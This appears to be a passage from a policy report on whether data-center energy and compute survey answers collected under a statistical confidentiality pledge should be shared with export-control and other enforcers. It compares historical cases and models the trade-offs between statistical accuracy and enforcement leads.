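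The senators could ask each company to consent to the release of its answers, which CIPSEA allows if the head of EIA approves. Companies that had kept their promises would have good reason to agree, and a refusal would look suspicious. The senators might get much of what they want this way, but a company under such public pressure would hardly feel free to refuse.

The senators also recommended making the collected information public, to establish confidence in EIA's surveys. Abbey replied that EIA planned a mandatory survey, but did not mention the companies' commitments or offer to publish individual companies' answers. Senator Warren's press release, *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), presented the mandatory survey as secured, but EIA's November notice left open whether there would be one.

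EIA probably has the power to make companies answer. The senators cited a section of the Federal Energy Administration Act that lets it demand information from anyone engaged in "major energy consumption". CIPSEA can cover mandatory surveys, so EIA could compel answers and still protect them. If EIA compelled answers without pledging confidentiality under CIPSEA, they would fall under the Federal Energy Administration Act's rule on sharing company data, over which EIA and the Justice Department disagreed in 1991. Companies could not then rely on EIA to keep their answers from investigators.

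### What utilities and grid operators collect

EIA already runs ten surveys of the electric power industry. The respondents are companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity or help keep the grid reliable, according to EIA's proposal to renew the surveys (EIA, 2025). Data centers appear in these surveys mostly as electricity customers.

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, and Congress completed it on December 1. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. EIA would collect the figures on Form EIA-861, which carries no statistical pledge under its current terms.

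Dry Fork would not fill in this form, and its power company might report only a combined figure for all the data centers it serves. But if Dry Fork is the only one, that figure is Dry Fork's own. The act also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. A figure from the energy survey could therefore help a regulator decide what one company owes.

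Grid operators need to identify individual sites. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, announced in July that it would create a registry of large users whose electricity it may cut during a shortage. Aton (2026) reported in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* that the plan covers users in 13 states, and the National Law Review described the registry as mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, has since approved a proposal that requires utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more. Dry Fork's site in Ohio is large enough to meet this threshold.

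PJM could not run the registry under a promise to use the data only for statistics, because that promise would forbid using the data to cut off a named customer or assign costs to one. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) quotes the Energy Department's argument to FERC that PJM should be able to track whether each project enters service or its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it. The department wanted this partly to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

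Grid reliability rules may add another set of records. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes grid standards, has proposed rules to FERC for computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The proposed rules concern grid stability, which depends more on when a site draws power and how much it draws than on what its chips compute.

### Bills written for oversight

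Some members of Congress want EIA to publish information about individual data centers. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on October 29, 2026. The bill would require EIA to collect and publish "comprehensive information" about existing and proposed sites (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). Operators would have to disclose who owns each site, how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that could fall on other customers.

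They would also have to disclose whether the owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials, and whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a school, hospital, home or national park. The answers would help people who live near a particular site, but a national total would be of little use to them. Vindman said the bill would "hold companies accountable".

A company that failed to report, or that gave incomplete or misleading information, could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. EIA expects all 1,400 respondents together to spend only slightly more than $1 million a year on Form EIA-872. Fines that large would probably deter most refusals, but they would also give companies a strong reason to interpret each question cautiously.

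If Congress passed this bill and EIA also began its statistical survey, EIA might have to publish Dry Fork's electricity figure from one form and protect the same figure on the other. The pledge would still protect anything EIA collected only on the statistical form, such as the kinds of servers on the site.

Other bills vary in who would collect the data and why:

- Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer want operators of AI data centers larger than 50 megawatts to file a yearly account of their environmental effects with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).
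- Representative Debbie Dingell's bill would create a federal permit system and make developers disclose a project's expected demand for resources before officials decide on a permit, as Edwards (2026), in *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills*, reported.
- Draft text from Representative Menendez's office (2025) would have EIA collect the energy use of each data center every six months.

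The first two would give the information to officials who regulate the companies that supply it. EPA enforces pollution law, and a permit office would use a developer's forecast to decide whether the developer could build. The Menendez draft is closer to an ordinary energy survey. In late October, Jones (2026) found in *Data Center Legislation Targets Footprint* that no single federal regime was in force, only proposals and rules moving at different speeds, and cautioned that not every proposal would become law.

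### Chip licenses and the 1981 opinion

BIS comes closer to measuring compute because it regulates chips. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule addresses remote access, in which a company rents time on chips in another country without importing them. To judge a license application, BIS would presumably need to know the site's location, users and number of chips.

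These records would clearly not be statistical, because BIS would use each one to decide whether to grant a license. They would cover only activities that need a license, so BIS could not use them to calculate a national total. But they would be more useful than an electricity survey to an official who wants to know what a particular Chinese customer can do.

BIS can share the information with other agencies. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, considered whether the Secretary of Commerce could approve the routine release of export-control information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It concluded that most of the information could go to them without any special approval.

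The opinion begins with the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which had replaced the Federal Reports Act and its four conditions in section 4(b). The new law let an agency share information it had collected by imposing identical questions or recordkeeping duties on ten or more people or firms outside the federal government, unless sharing was "inconsistent with any applicable law". Such collections included license applications and most reporting forms.

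The office then concluded from the committee reports that a law counted as inconsistent only if it forbade sharing between agencies or disclosure to anyone outside the agency. A "mere prohibition on disclosure to the public" would not usually be enough. An early Senate version of the bill had also exempted disclosures that conflicted with an agency's policy, but the Senate removed that exemption before passing the bill. An agency that had promised confidentiality only as a matter of policy therefore could not claim on that basis that the law forbade sharing.

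The Export Administration Act of 1979 had its own confidentiality clause, part of which said that certain information "shall not be published or disclosed" without a finding by the Secretary. Read literally, that might have covered disclosure to the FBI. The office read the debates in Congress and found that members had worried about foreign and domestic competitors learning exporters' customers and prices. It concluded that the clause restricted only disclosure to the public.

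Information that BIS's predecessors had gathered outside a standard collection was a harder case. The office decided that the Secretary could still approve its release to other agencies, even for a whole class of records at once. The President could order the Secretary to make that decision, as President Carter had done. For standard collections, the office rejected the Commerce Department's argument that the Trade Secrets Act barred sharing, because the 1980 act authorized the disclosure.

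The opinion did leave exporters some protection. Agencies that received the records had to follow the Commerce Department's limits on publishing them, so a company's rivals could not get its figures just because the FBI had them.

Congress has since replaced the 1979 act, but current law is at least as open to sharing. The Paperwork Reduction Act still has the sharing clause in nearly the same words. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps license information from the public unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. It also requires the agencies that enforce export controls to exchange licensing and enforcement information with each other. If Dry Fork told BIS about its chips in a license application, it should expect that other enforcement agencies could get that information.

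CIPSEA easily meets the test in the 1981 opinion because it forbids an agency to give protected answers to another agency for law enforcement. BIS therefore could not use the Paperwork Reduction Act to get responses to Form EIA-872 from EIA. The 2018 export law leaves slightly more doubt. It requires certain federal officials to share information relevant to enforcing export controls, and it exempts information protected by section 9 of Title 13 but does not mention CIPSEA. Because the Energy Department takes part in export licensing, an aggressive lawyer might argue that the duty to share extends to EIA, which is part of the department.

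EIA should win that argument, because Congress re-enacted CIPSEA, with an explicit ban on nonstatistical disclosure, a few months after it passed the export law. But Congress could have prevented the argument by naming CIPSEA alongside section 9, and EIA would rather not rely on a careful reading of two statutes while BIS is pressing for an answer.

### The 2023 reporting order

The United States has tried to collect direct reports of compute. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. Until the department set a different threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and total computing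 power of each large computing cluster they had.

Dry Fork's site illustrates the scale of the training threshold, which was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each of the site's 30,000 chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, together they perform 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and would need about 96 days to reach the threshold. A customer who rented the whole site for a summer might stay just below the threshold, but would cross it by keeping the site until the autumn.

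The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in one data center with very fast internal connections. Dry Fork's chips would reach 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, so the company would not have had to report the site. If it replaced them with chips four times as fast, the site would reach 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> and exceed the threshold, even if the new chips used no more electricity.

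The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. The act restricts publishing or disclosing information that companies supply in confidence, but its wording closely resembles the clause that the Office of Legal Counsel read narrowly in 1981. It does not limit the information to statistical use, and the reports were meant to tell officials what particular companies were building and what their safety tests had found.

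BIS proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. The government lost its broadest planned source of compute data, and it had never promised companies that it would use the data only for statistical purposes.

### The European database

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires reporting from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, half of EIA's proposed threshold. Under a 2024 regulation supplementing the directive, operators report their energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic to a European database every year. They also report their server and storage capacity.

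The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU, and the regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep figures for individual sites confidential. This resembles EIA's plan, but the legal basis is different. The data are collected under an energy-efficiency law, not under the regulation on European statistics, whose Article 20 limits the use of confidential data to statistical purposes.

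The database is also the first stage of a scheme to rate the sustainability of data centers, and rating a particular site is a nonstatistical purpose. European law therefore keeps an operator's answers secret from the public and its rivals, but doesn't clearly bar officials from using them in decisions about that operator.

The European scheme is one of the few that directly measure something like compute, because it includes a figure for server capacity. That figure suits ordinary servers better than AI servers, which do most of their work on specialized chips. A site full of advanced chips could therefore look less powerful in the database than it is.

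### Electricity as a stand-in for compute

Most of these collections measure electricity, which is a fair guide to demand on the grid but a poor guide to what a site's chips can do, and an even worse way to find missing chips. Dry Fork's 30,000 chips, running 70% of the time, do the same work as 32,000 chips running about 66% of the time. Both would use roughly similar amounts of electricity, so BIS would have little reason to suspect from the power company's meter or an electricity survey that 2,000 chips had gone abroad.

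In the table, a collection counts as measuring compute only if it covers chips, servers or computing operations. For bills and proposals, the table lists the uses their sponsors intend.

| Collection | Status in December 2026 | What it measures | Who holds it | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed, to start in 2027 | Electricity and site characteristics; compute only if the final form asks about servers or chips | EIA | Statistical only, under CIPSEA |
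| EIA pilots | Voluntary, in 2026 | Electricity, cooling and some server data | EIA | Testing questions, research and publications |
| Form EIA-861, with separate data-center sales | Congress has passed the change | Electricity only | EIA | Statistics, regulation and law enforcement, under the form's present terms |
| PJM registry | FERC has approved reporting by utilities | Electricity only | PJM | Managing the grid, including cutting power to named users |
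| Data Center Oversight Act | Bill | Electricity, water, ownership and costs | EIA | Publication and public oversight |
| Barragán and Beyer bill | Bill | Environmental footprint | EPA | Environmental oversight |
| BIS licenses for remote chip access | In force since November 19, 2026 | Compute, for licensed activities | BIS | Licensing and enforcement, with sharing between agencies |
| Executive Order 14110 reports | Revoked in January 2025 | Compute, in training runs and large clusters | Commerce Department | National security and AI safety oversight |
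| EU data-center database | In force | Electricity, water and some server capacity | European Commission and member states | Published totals, energy policy and site ratings |

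## What regulators give up

Under EIA's planned pledge for Form EIA-872, a company could truthfully report data showing that it is breaking an export rule, and EIA would not tell BIS. Enforcers have long objected to this kind of secrecy. FTC chairman Edward Howrey did so forcefully in 1953, as did Congressman Emanuel Celler in 1962.

### The case for opening the files

The FTC could legally demand from companies the kind of information they reported to the Census Bureau, but the bureau would show the FTC only what it showed the public. In his memorandum to the committee reviewing the bureau's programs, which Anderson and Seltzer quote, Howrey complained that the FTC therefore had to either collect the same facts again or go without information "essential to the discharge of its statutory duties".

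Celler thought the secrecy was wrong as well as wasteful. When Congress was considering whether to protect companies' file copies, he testified that agencies should generally be able to use one another's files to enforce the law. Otherwise, he said, justice became a game of "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". He added that free enterprise depended on the government's ability to enforce the antitrust laws.

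These arguments are at least as strong for compute. Suppose BIS lends EIA its list of licensed data centers so that EIA can check whether its survey has missed any, and EIA also asks in the survey who rents the chips. An EIA analyst finds a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips that a Chinese company is renting, and the site is not on BIS's list. The government has enough evidence to open a case, but the analyst may not tell BIS. The operator keeps its customer and competes with companies that applied for licenses. CIPSEA makes no exception for dangerous cases, so the result would be the same if the customer were using the chips to design weapons.

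That outcome is hard to defend to anyone who looks only at this one cluster. But Howrey and Celler both assumed that the returns would contain the same facts without the promise. The FTC staff who asked Ed Goldfield for census forms evidently didn't, since they wanted the forms because companies had felt safe filling them in. A House subcommittee rejected Celler's proposal, and a 1963 account that Anderson and Seltzer quote points to the confidence the Census Bureau had earned among businesses. Celler's other argument, that people have a right to know what their government knows, fitted his proposal poorly because he wanted to open the returns to prosecutors, who would not necessarily have published them.

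### What a closed file costs

The most serious loss for regulators is leads. BIS has the power to demand Dry Fork's invoices, but it needs some reason to pick Dry Fork out of 1,400 sites. In *St. Regis*, Chief Justice Warren remarked that the FTC could get the facts "through spade work." That was fair enough for a company the FTC had been investigating for five years, but it would be little help to an agency that didn't know which site to investigate.

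Lost evidence matters less, because the firewall protects only the submitted form, and regulators can still ask the company for the underlying facts. In *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined how Congress had drawn this line for census reports in 1962. The House committee had rejected wording that would have protected census "information, reports and other data", and the Bureau of the Budget had urged it to protect only companies' file copies of their reports. The court concluded that a regulator may ask a company the same question as the Census Bureau, as long as it does not demand the identical answer. For example, a company that gave the bureau a junior manager's estimate could give the regulator a figure that its auditors had checked.

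BIS would still lose the chance to compare the two answers. If Dry Fork told EIA it had 30,000 chips and told BIS it had 32,000, the contradiction would be good evidence of a lie, but EIA could not reveal it. BIS could demand Dry Fork's copy of the EIA form, which CIPSEA does not protect, but it would have to think to request it.

Duplicate forms mainly burden companies. The committee that heard Howrey's complaint suggested letting a company ask the Census Bureau, in writing, to send a copy of its return to another agency. This would spare honest companies some work, but a violator would be unlikely to ask.

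Delay is probably worse for compute than it was for the industries the FTC investigated, because an operator can ship a rack of chips in days, whereas St. Regis could hardly move its paper mills during its dispute with the FTC. BIS can subpoena a single company fairly quickly, but a new form for the whole industry needs public comment and OMB's approval, and companies may challenge it in court. BIS's 2024 proposal for quarterly compute reports never became a final rule.

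The last drawback is embarrassment. Suppose a newspaper exposes an unlicensed cluster, and a congressional committee then learns that EIA has had the operator's return for eleven months. EIA's administrator could correctly explain that the law forbade any warning to BIS, but would still look ridiculous. Celler told his colleagues that the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Mines and the Bureau of the Budget were among the "worst offenders" in a "dangerous climate of secrecy". Embarrassment costs little money, but it may be the drawback most likely to end the promise of confidentiality. The Interior Department opened its oil files in 1957, within seven months of an embarrassing Senate hearing.

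### Two reports of the same injury

The Labor Department has run duplicate collections of injury data for three decades. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers, while its Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about injuries under a CIPSEA pledge. The survey shows which industries are dangerous, but the bureau can't tell OSHA which factories are. In 1995 OSHA therefore began its own yearly collection from about 80,000 establishments in hazardous industries, partly to decide where to enforce the rules. It expected about 4% of them to be in the bureau's survey too. Those establishments could send OSHA a photocopy of the first two pages of their survey form, which the bureau itself could not share.

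According to an OSHA comparison, more than 370,000 establishments sent OSHA a summary of their injuries in 2024, while the statistical survey sampled about 230,000. OSHA does little checking before it publishes most of these reports under the employer's name. The bureau questions employers about suspicious figures and publishes only estimates.

Since 2020, some employers have been able to use a data link to copy what they reported to OSHA into the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of workplace injuries and illnesses. The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* explains that data move only from OSHA to the bureau. The bureau also prevents OSHA from learning which establishments are in the survey, even when they use the link. The link saves less work than one might hope, since only 8,220 of the about 144,000 establishments that answered the 2023 survey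 online used it successfully. An employer must have reported to OSHA first, and the bureau must be certain that both reports cover the same workplace. This is difficult because employers largely decide for themselves what to count as one establishment.

The duplication at least takes employers little time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Collection Request* (2024) estimated that 228,200 responses would take 214,904 hours, or slightly less than an hour each, compared with nearly nine hours for EIA's form. Many employers can copy their answers from injury logs that OSHA already makes them keep.

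OSHA's bigger problem is that many employers do not file the required summary. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that OSHA received it for only 35% of establishments for 2016, 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018. By contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 2010 that more than 90% of establishments answered its survey, though the rate has since fallen somewhat.

The pledge doesn't explain the whole difference. The bureau writes to every establishment in its sample and sends reminders to those that don't answer, while OSHA relies more on announcements and outreach. NASP reported that OSHA identified about 220,000 employers in 2019 that might not have filed, but mailed postcards to only 27,000 of them. Over about 21 months, OSHA cited 255 employers for failing to report. A regulator that sends its own form also has to follow up with companies that don't respond.

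The pledge also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes studies that compared the Bureau's survey with workers' compensation records in selected states. Some found that the survey missed between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method, while other researchers thought the undercount was small. One possible reason for missed cases is that the survey draws on the same logs that OSHA can inspect. An employer that leaves an injury off the log to deceive OSHA will probably leave it off the protected survey too.

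Many errors have mundane causes. *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* traces most of the inconsistent injury rates in OSHA's data to employers that overstated their hours or headcounts. This is some evidence that not every wrong answer hides a violation, although a check for implausible figures would miss injuries that nobody recorded.

A compute survey could have the same weakness as the injury survey. If Dry Fork had falsified its chip inventory in case BIS asked for it, an accountant unaware of this might copy the false figure onto EIA's form. The pledge would protect the form, but the company would have no accurate record to use in filling it in.

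### A regulator that ran its own protected survey

The FTC tried to avoid a separate statistical agency. By the early 1970s many large companies sold so many unrelated products that their published accounts no longer showed which industries were profitable. The FTC's Line of Business program made them report revenues, costs, profits and assets separately for each industry. The American Antitrust Institute's *FTC Bureau of Economics History* (2018) says the program covered about 460 companies and more than 4,000 lines of business.

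*Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (S.D.N.Y. 1975), an early federal court ruling, quotes FTC confidentiality rules that covered company names, financial data and everything else respondents supplied. Later regulations allowed the FTC to use the data only to compile statistical reports. But the FTC also wanted the reports to help it decide which industries to investigate. When an industry has only three large companies, deciding to investigate it is nearly the same as deciding to investigate those companies. A BIS survey of compute would have the same problem even if BIS never used an individual answer.

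In August 1975 the FTC ordered about 450 manufacturers to file reports for 1974. It refused requests from 180 of them to withdraw the order, and the dispute went to court. Nine of the companies were already defending themselves against FTC charges in the Exxon and Kellogg cases, and feared that the lawyers prosecuting them would get the data. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FTC in 1978, holding that this fear did not justify withholding the reports and that the companies could object to any misuse of the data in the cases against them.

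The companies bore nearly all the expense. GAO (1979) put the FTC's own costs at about $1.2 million over five years and said companies might spend more than $37 million on four annual forms. The FTC expected each form to take 960 hours and cost $24,000 on average. Five of the companies in court estimated costs of between $150,000 and $3 million, but the trial judge thought most of these figures were too high and the largest was unsupported.

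The form allowed unaudited estimates, and GAO suggested that companies would be more willing to use them if the FTC's staff earned their trust by carefully keeping confidentiality pledges. A company that expects its answer to be used in court will pay accountants to check it. An unprotected form can therefore cost more to fill in than a protected one with the same questions.

By April 1979 the program had published no reports, mainly because of the litigation. The FTC eventually collected data for 1974 through 1977, suspended the program in 1981 and formally ended it in 1984. James Miller, the FTC's chairman from 1981, later said that the program had influential opponents in Congress. Ira Millstein, a lawyer for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies, encouraged them. He had also represented companies in the 1978 appeal. Some economists had meanwhile lost faith in comparisons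 of accounting profits, so fear of prosecution was not the program's only obstacle.

Frederic Scherer, a former head of the FTC's economics bureau, believed that this fear, more than the cost, explained the opposition. According to the American Antitrust Institute history, the fear may have had some basis, since a project that used the data to choose cases lasted into the early 1980s. The history reports no leak of a company's return, and the data are still confidential. The companies remained suspicious anyway. Judge Sofaer's 1984 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* considered a suit by four large manufacturers to keep outside research consultants from seeing their reports.

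The FTC's older Quarterly Financial Report, which collected companies' income and balance sheets, lasted longer and moved to the Census Bureau in January 1983. According to the history, the move was a sensible transfer to an agency that specialized in collecting data, so it is only weak evidence that companies prefer to answer statisticians.

### Twenty violators among 1,400 sites

A hypothetical example helps show what BIS would give up under a firewall. Suppose 1,400 data centers file Form EIA-872, and 20 of them are breaking a rule in a way that a truthful answer would reveal. The average site draws 50 megawatts, so the true national total is 70,000 megawatts. The number of sites and the price of a form are EIA's estimates, and the other figures are invented.

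If all 20 violators answer truthfully under the firewall, the total is accurate, but BIS gets no leads. Open access would give BIS 5 leads rather than 20, because only 5 violators would still report truthfully once they expected BIS to read the form. Those 5 might do so because they don't realize that the rule applies to them.

The 15 other violators now report half their capacity, which lowers the total by 375 megawatts. That 0.5% error is too small to mislead many planners. The larger risk comes from the 1,380 sites that have broken no rule. If their lawyers start reading every question narrowly, and the sites report 3% too little on average, the total loses another 2,070 megawatts. It is then 3.5% too low, and the missing capacity equals about 40 sites the size of Dry Fork's.

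BIS could instead send companies its own regulatory form. Companies would presumably answer it as they would an EIA form that BIS could read, so BIS would get the same 5 leads. EIA's form would stay protected, and its total would stay accurate. If the BIS form cost companies as much as EIA's, they would pay about $1.16 million more a year, or roughly $232,000 per lead.

| Arrangement | Leads for BIS | National total | Yearly cost to companies |
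|---|---|---|---|
| One protected form | 0 | Accurate | $1.16 million |
| One form open to BIS | 5 | 3.5% too low | $1.16 million |
| A protected form and a BIS form | 5 | Accurate | $2.32 million |

The price is a rough estimate because companies would check a BIS form more carefully. If this tripled the form's cost to about $3.5 million, a single form open to BIS would cost the same, since it would need the same care. Keeping the two forms separate would still add only $1.16 million, the cost of the protected form. That would buy an accurate total instead of one that is 3.5% too low, which seems worth the money if officials use the total to plan power plants.

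BIS might also need to ask fewer companies. If its rule applied only to the 200 largest sites, filling out a form would cost them about $165,000 together at EIA's average, though large sites would probably pay more than average.

Regulators could get all 20 leads only if Congress opened returns that companies had already filed under the pledge, as it did in 1942. This would work only once, because violators would expect it the following year.

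### When open access wins

Open access looks better if lies are easy to detect. Suppose a violator that admits the truth pays a fine of $10 million, and one that BIS catches lying pays that fine plus $10 million more. If BIS catches one lie in ten, lying costs $2 million on average, and a violator that cares only about money will lie. If BIS catches eight in ten, lying costs $16 million on average, and the truth is cheaper. In general, a violator does better to tell the truth when

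*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*),

where *p* is the chance that BIS catches a lie, *V* is the fine for the violation and *L* is the extra penalty for lying. With these fines, the truth becomes cheaper once BIS catches more than half of all lies. If the extra penalty were $30 million, one in four would be enough.

Chip sales and power records could make detection much more likely. An operator that bought 20,000 chips openly and draws 40 megawatts can't plausibly report 2,000 chips. If all 20 violators answered truthfully, and other companies saw no reason to distort their answers, a single open form would give BIS 20 leads and EIA an accurate total. A separate BIS form would then add $1.16 million in costs without any further benefit.

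Regulators could not catch Dry Fork so easily with the same records. If it falsely reported 32,000 chips, the number would match the chip maker's sales records, and the missing 2,000 would barely affect the electricity meter reading. Sales and power records would also reveal little about who rents the chips or what they run, so companies could still give misleading answers about both.

Other records that would expose most lies on the form would probably also expose many of the violations. BIS might find 16 of the 20 violators from sales and power records alone, and the form would then add only four. An open form is most useful when other records show what a company should have but not where it is.

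The table shows how other changes affect the choice. "Two forms" means a protected EIA form and a separate BIS form.

| Change to the starting figures | Open access | Two forms | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only violators shade their answers | 5 leads, total 0.5% too low | 5 leads, accurate total | Probably open access |
| One lying violator has 10% of all capacity and hides half of it | 5 leads, total at least 5% too low | 5 leads, accurate total | Two forms |
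| Only 46% of sites file the BIS form | 5 leads, total 3.5% too low | About 2 leads, accurate total | Depends on the value of the 3 extra leads |
| Congress does not allow a BIS form | 5 leads, total 3.5% too low | Not available; a protected form alone gives no leads | Depends on the value of all 5 leads |

The result for a 0.5% error supports part of Howrey and Celler's argument. If only ordinary violators changed their answers, a firewall would prevent very little error in the statistics. The case for a firewall depends on how the largest operators and the companies with nothing to hide would react. The best historical evidence on this is Richard Scammon's 1961 letter about the missing company reports.

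A 46% filing rate would be as bad as OSHA's for 2018, but BIS should be able to do better because 1,400 data centers are much easier to track than 459,000 workplaces. Congress's attitude is harder to predict. The companies that fought the FTC's survey lost in court, but the program ended anyway, and the owners of large data centers might fight a BIS form just as hard.

BIS is also poorly placed to judge the choice alone, because open access would give it leads without running its own survey, while utilities and planners would have to work with less accurate totals.

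## Making the promise harder to break

A firewall deprives enforcers of some leads every year, and a government can tolerate that loss for decades. It is more likely to break its promise of confidentiality when one set of files suddenly becomes very valuable. Officials may make the promise sincerely and collect honest answers because companies believe them. Once they have the answers, they no longer need the promise to get them, and using them against the companies becomes tempting. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. Their usual example is a government that promises low inflation but can gain by creating more of it once workers have agreed their wages. A company that understands the temptation may doubt even a sincere promise.

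### When a breach pays

Suppose that reliable compute statistics are worth *v* to the government each year, and that opening the files to investigators would bring a one-time gain of *B*. After a breach, companies stop answering truthfully, and from the next year on the statistics are worthless. The government values a benefit next year at only a fraction *d* of the same benefit now (the discount factor). The statistics it would lose are therefore worth *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *dv*/(1 − *d*). A government that weighs nothing else will break its promise when

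*B* > *dv* / (1 − *d*).

If *v* is 10 and *d* is 0.9, the future loss is 90. A smuggling case worth 5 would not justify a breach, but a crisis in which the files are worth 150 would.

The loss may look smaller than 90 to the people who decide. If they see only a one-in-three chance that companies will find out, they expect to lose 30, which helps explain why Peyton Stapp wanted so few people to know about the oil companies' files. An official who expects to leave soon may care much less about later years, and with *d* at 0.5 the loss is only 10. Distrust also leads to more distrust, because it reduces the loss from a breach. If companies already shade their answers and the statistics are worth only 4 a year, the loss is 36, although shaded answers would be less useful to investigators too.

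Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a breach is 2% a year, the promise has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years (0.98^20). The real risk is unknown. Congress has suspended the guarantee for business census returns once since 1909, which suggests a rate slightly below 1% a year, but one event is a poor basis for an estimate.

### Limits written into law

A bar on using returns as evidence makes a breach less useful to investigators. They could not present a return in court, as some FTC staff reportedly hoped to do with census returns, but they could still use it as a lead and build the case on other records. Congress could also bar evidence derived from the return, but Dry Fork would then have to show how the investigation began, and BIS would hold most of the records that could prove it. An evidence bar also offers little protection when the government can act without going to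 court, as the Army did when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

Congress could add a clause to CIPSEA, which has none now, providing that no later law overrides it unless that law names it. The clause would guard against accidental overrides and ingenious readings of broad laws. For example, a 2022 law requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to the government's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the U.S. Code. If EIA asked why Dry Fork's power use fell in March and the company blamed ransomware, a lawyer could argue that EIA had to hand over the form. The cybersecurity agency would have to honor any stricter confidentiality duties that EIA had, but the form would still have gone to another agency. Congress was probably not thinking of statistical surveys when it passed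 the 2022 law, and a naming clause would make it safer to read that law as not covering them.

Such a clause cannot stop a Congress that wants the data. The Constitution gives every Congress the same power to make laws, so a later one can name CIPSEA, repeal the naming clause, or pass a law so plain that courts apply it anyway. Courts can use the clause to work out what legislators probably meant, but not to limit what they may do. Binding Congress would take a constitutional rule like the one the German court applied to the census in 1983. A naming clause does force the sponsors of an override to be open about it, which gives companies and statisticians something to object to, though this would help less in the weeks after an attack than in a quiet year.

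### Keeping records out of reach

If the agency collecting the data is outside the enforcing department, the head of that department cannot give it orders. For a compute survey, this is an advantage of EIA over the Census Bureau, which is in the Commerce Department with BIS. The protection is limited, since the President can press both departments and replace an unhelpful official. The Attorney General obtained the Bureau of Mines' oil files even though the Bureau was in a different department from the antitrust investigators.

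Early deletion is stronger because no order or later law can reach a record that no longer exists. Anderson and Seltzer note that in the late nineteenth century, Australian statistical officials were willing to destroy individual schedules to keep the answers confidential. Suppose a breach would cost Dry Fork a $10 million fine, and the risk of a breach is 2% a year. The expected cost is about $3.3 million if EIA keeps the company's answer for 20 years, but about $400,000 if it deletes the answer after two.

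EIA could not delete everything immediately because it needs last year's answers to spot errors and to fill in for companies that reply late. Copies may survive in backups or with outside researchers, and federal agencies generally need the National Archives' approval to destroy records. An official who burned the files after a subpoena threat, as Ethelbert Stewart is said to have promised to do, might face prosecution, so the agency needs to be following a fixed deletion schedule before anyone asks for the files.

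A more radical method is to compute the totals before any company's figure reaches the government. Dry Fork could split its 60 megawatts into three random-looking numbers that add up to 60, such as 512, −730 and 278. It would send one to EIA, one to a university and one to an accounting firm, and every other operator would do the same. Each of the three organizations would add up the numbers it received. Adding their three sums would give the national total without any of them learning Dry Fork's figure.

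The method fails if the three organizations pool their numbers, whether by choice or because a court or a new law forces them to. The method also makes errors hard to catch. EIA would never see Dry Fork's answers, so it could not call about a suspicious one, and a false figure from the largest operator would enter the total unchecked.

### Raising the price of a breach

Congress could make companies' duty to report end automatically if anyone uses a return for enforcement. Officials who had hoped companies would keep answering after a breach would then have to expect to lose the survey. In the example, officials who expected to lose 30 would instead lose the full 90 once the breach came to light, though that would still be too little to protect files worth 150.

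Someone also has to establish that a breach has happened. The 1943 list of Japanese Americans stayed hidden for 64 years, and a suspension that late would not deter anyone. Companies that dislike the survey would have a motive to allege breaches, so a court should probably decide whether one occurred. If Congress itself opened the files, it could cancel the suspension in the same bill.

Damages, which CIPSEA does not provide, would give companies a reason to look for breaches. A fixed sum for each misused return would work better than compensation for proven losses, because losses would be hard to prove and a court would be unlikely to compensate a smuggler for a deserved fine. At $100,000 per return, misusing all 1,400 returns in EIA's planned survey would cost the government $140 million. In the units of the example, damages worth 70 would raise the cost of a breach from 90 to 160, just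 enough to protect files worth 150.

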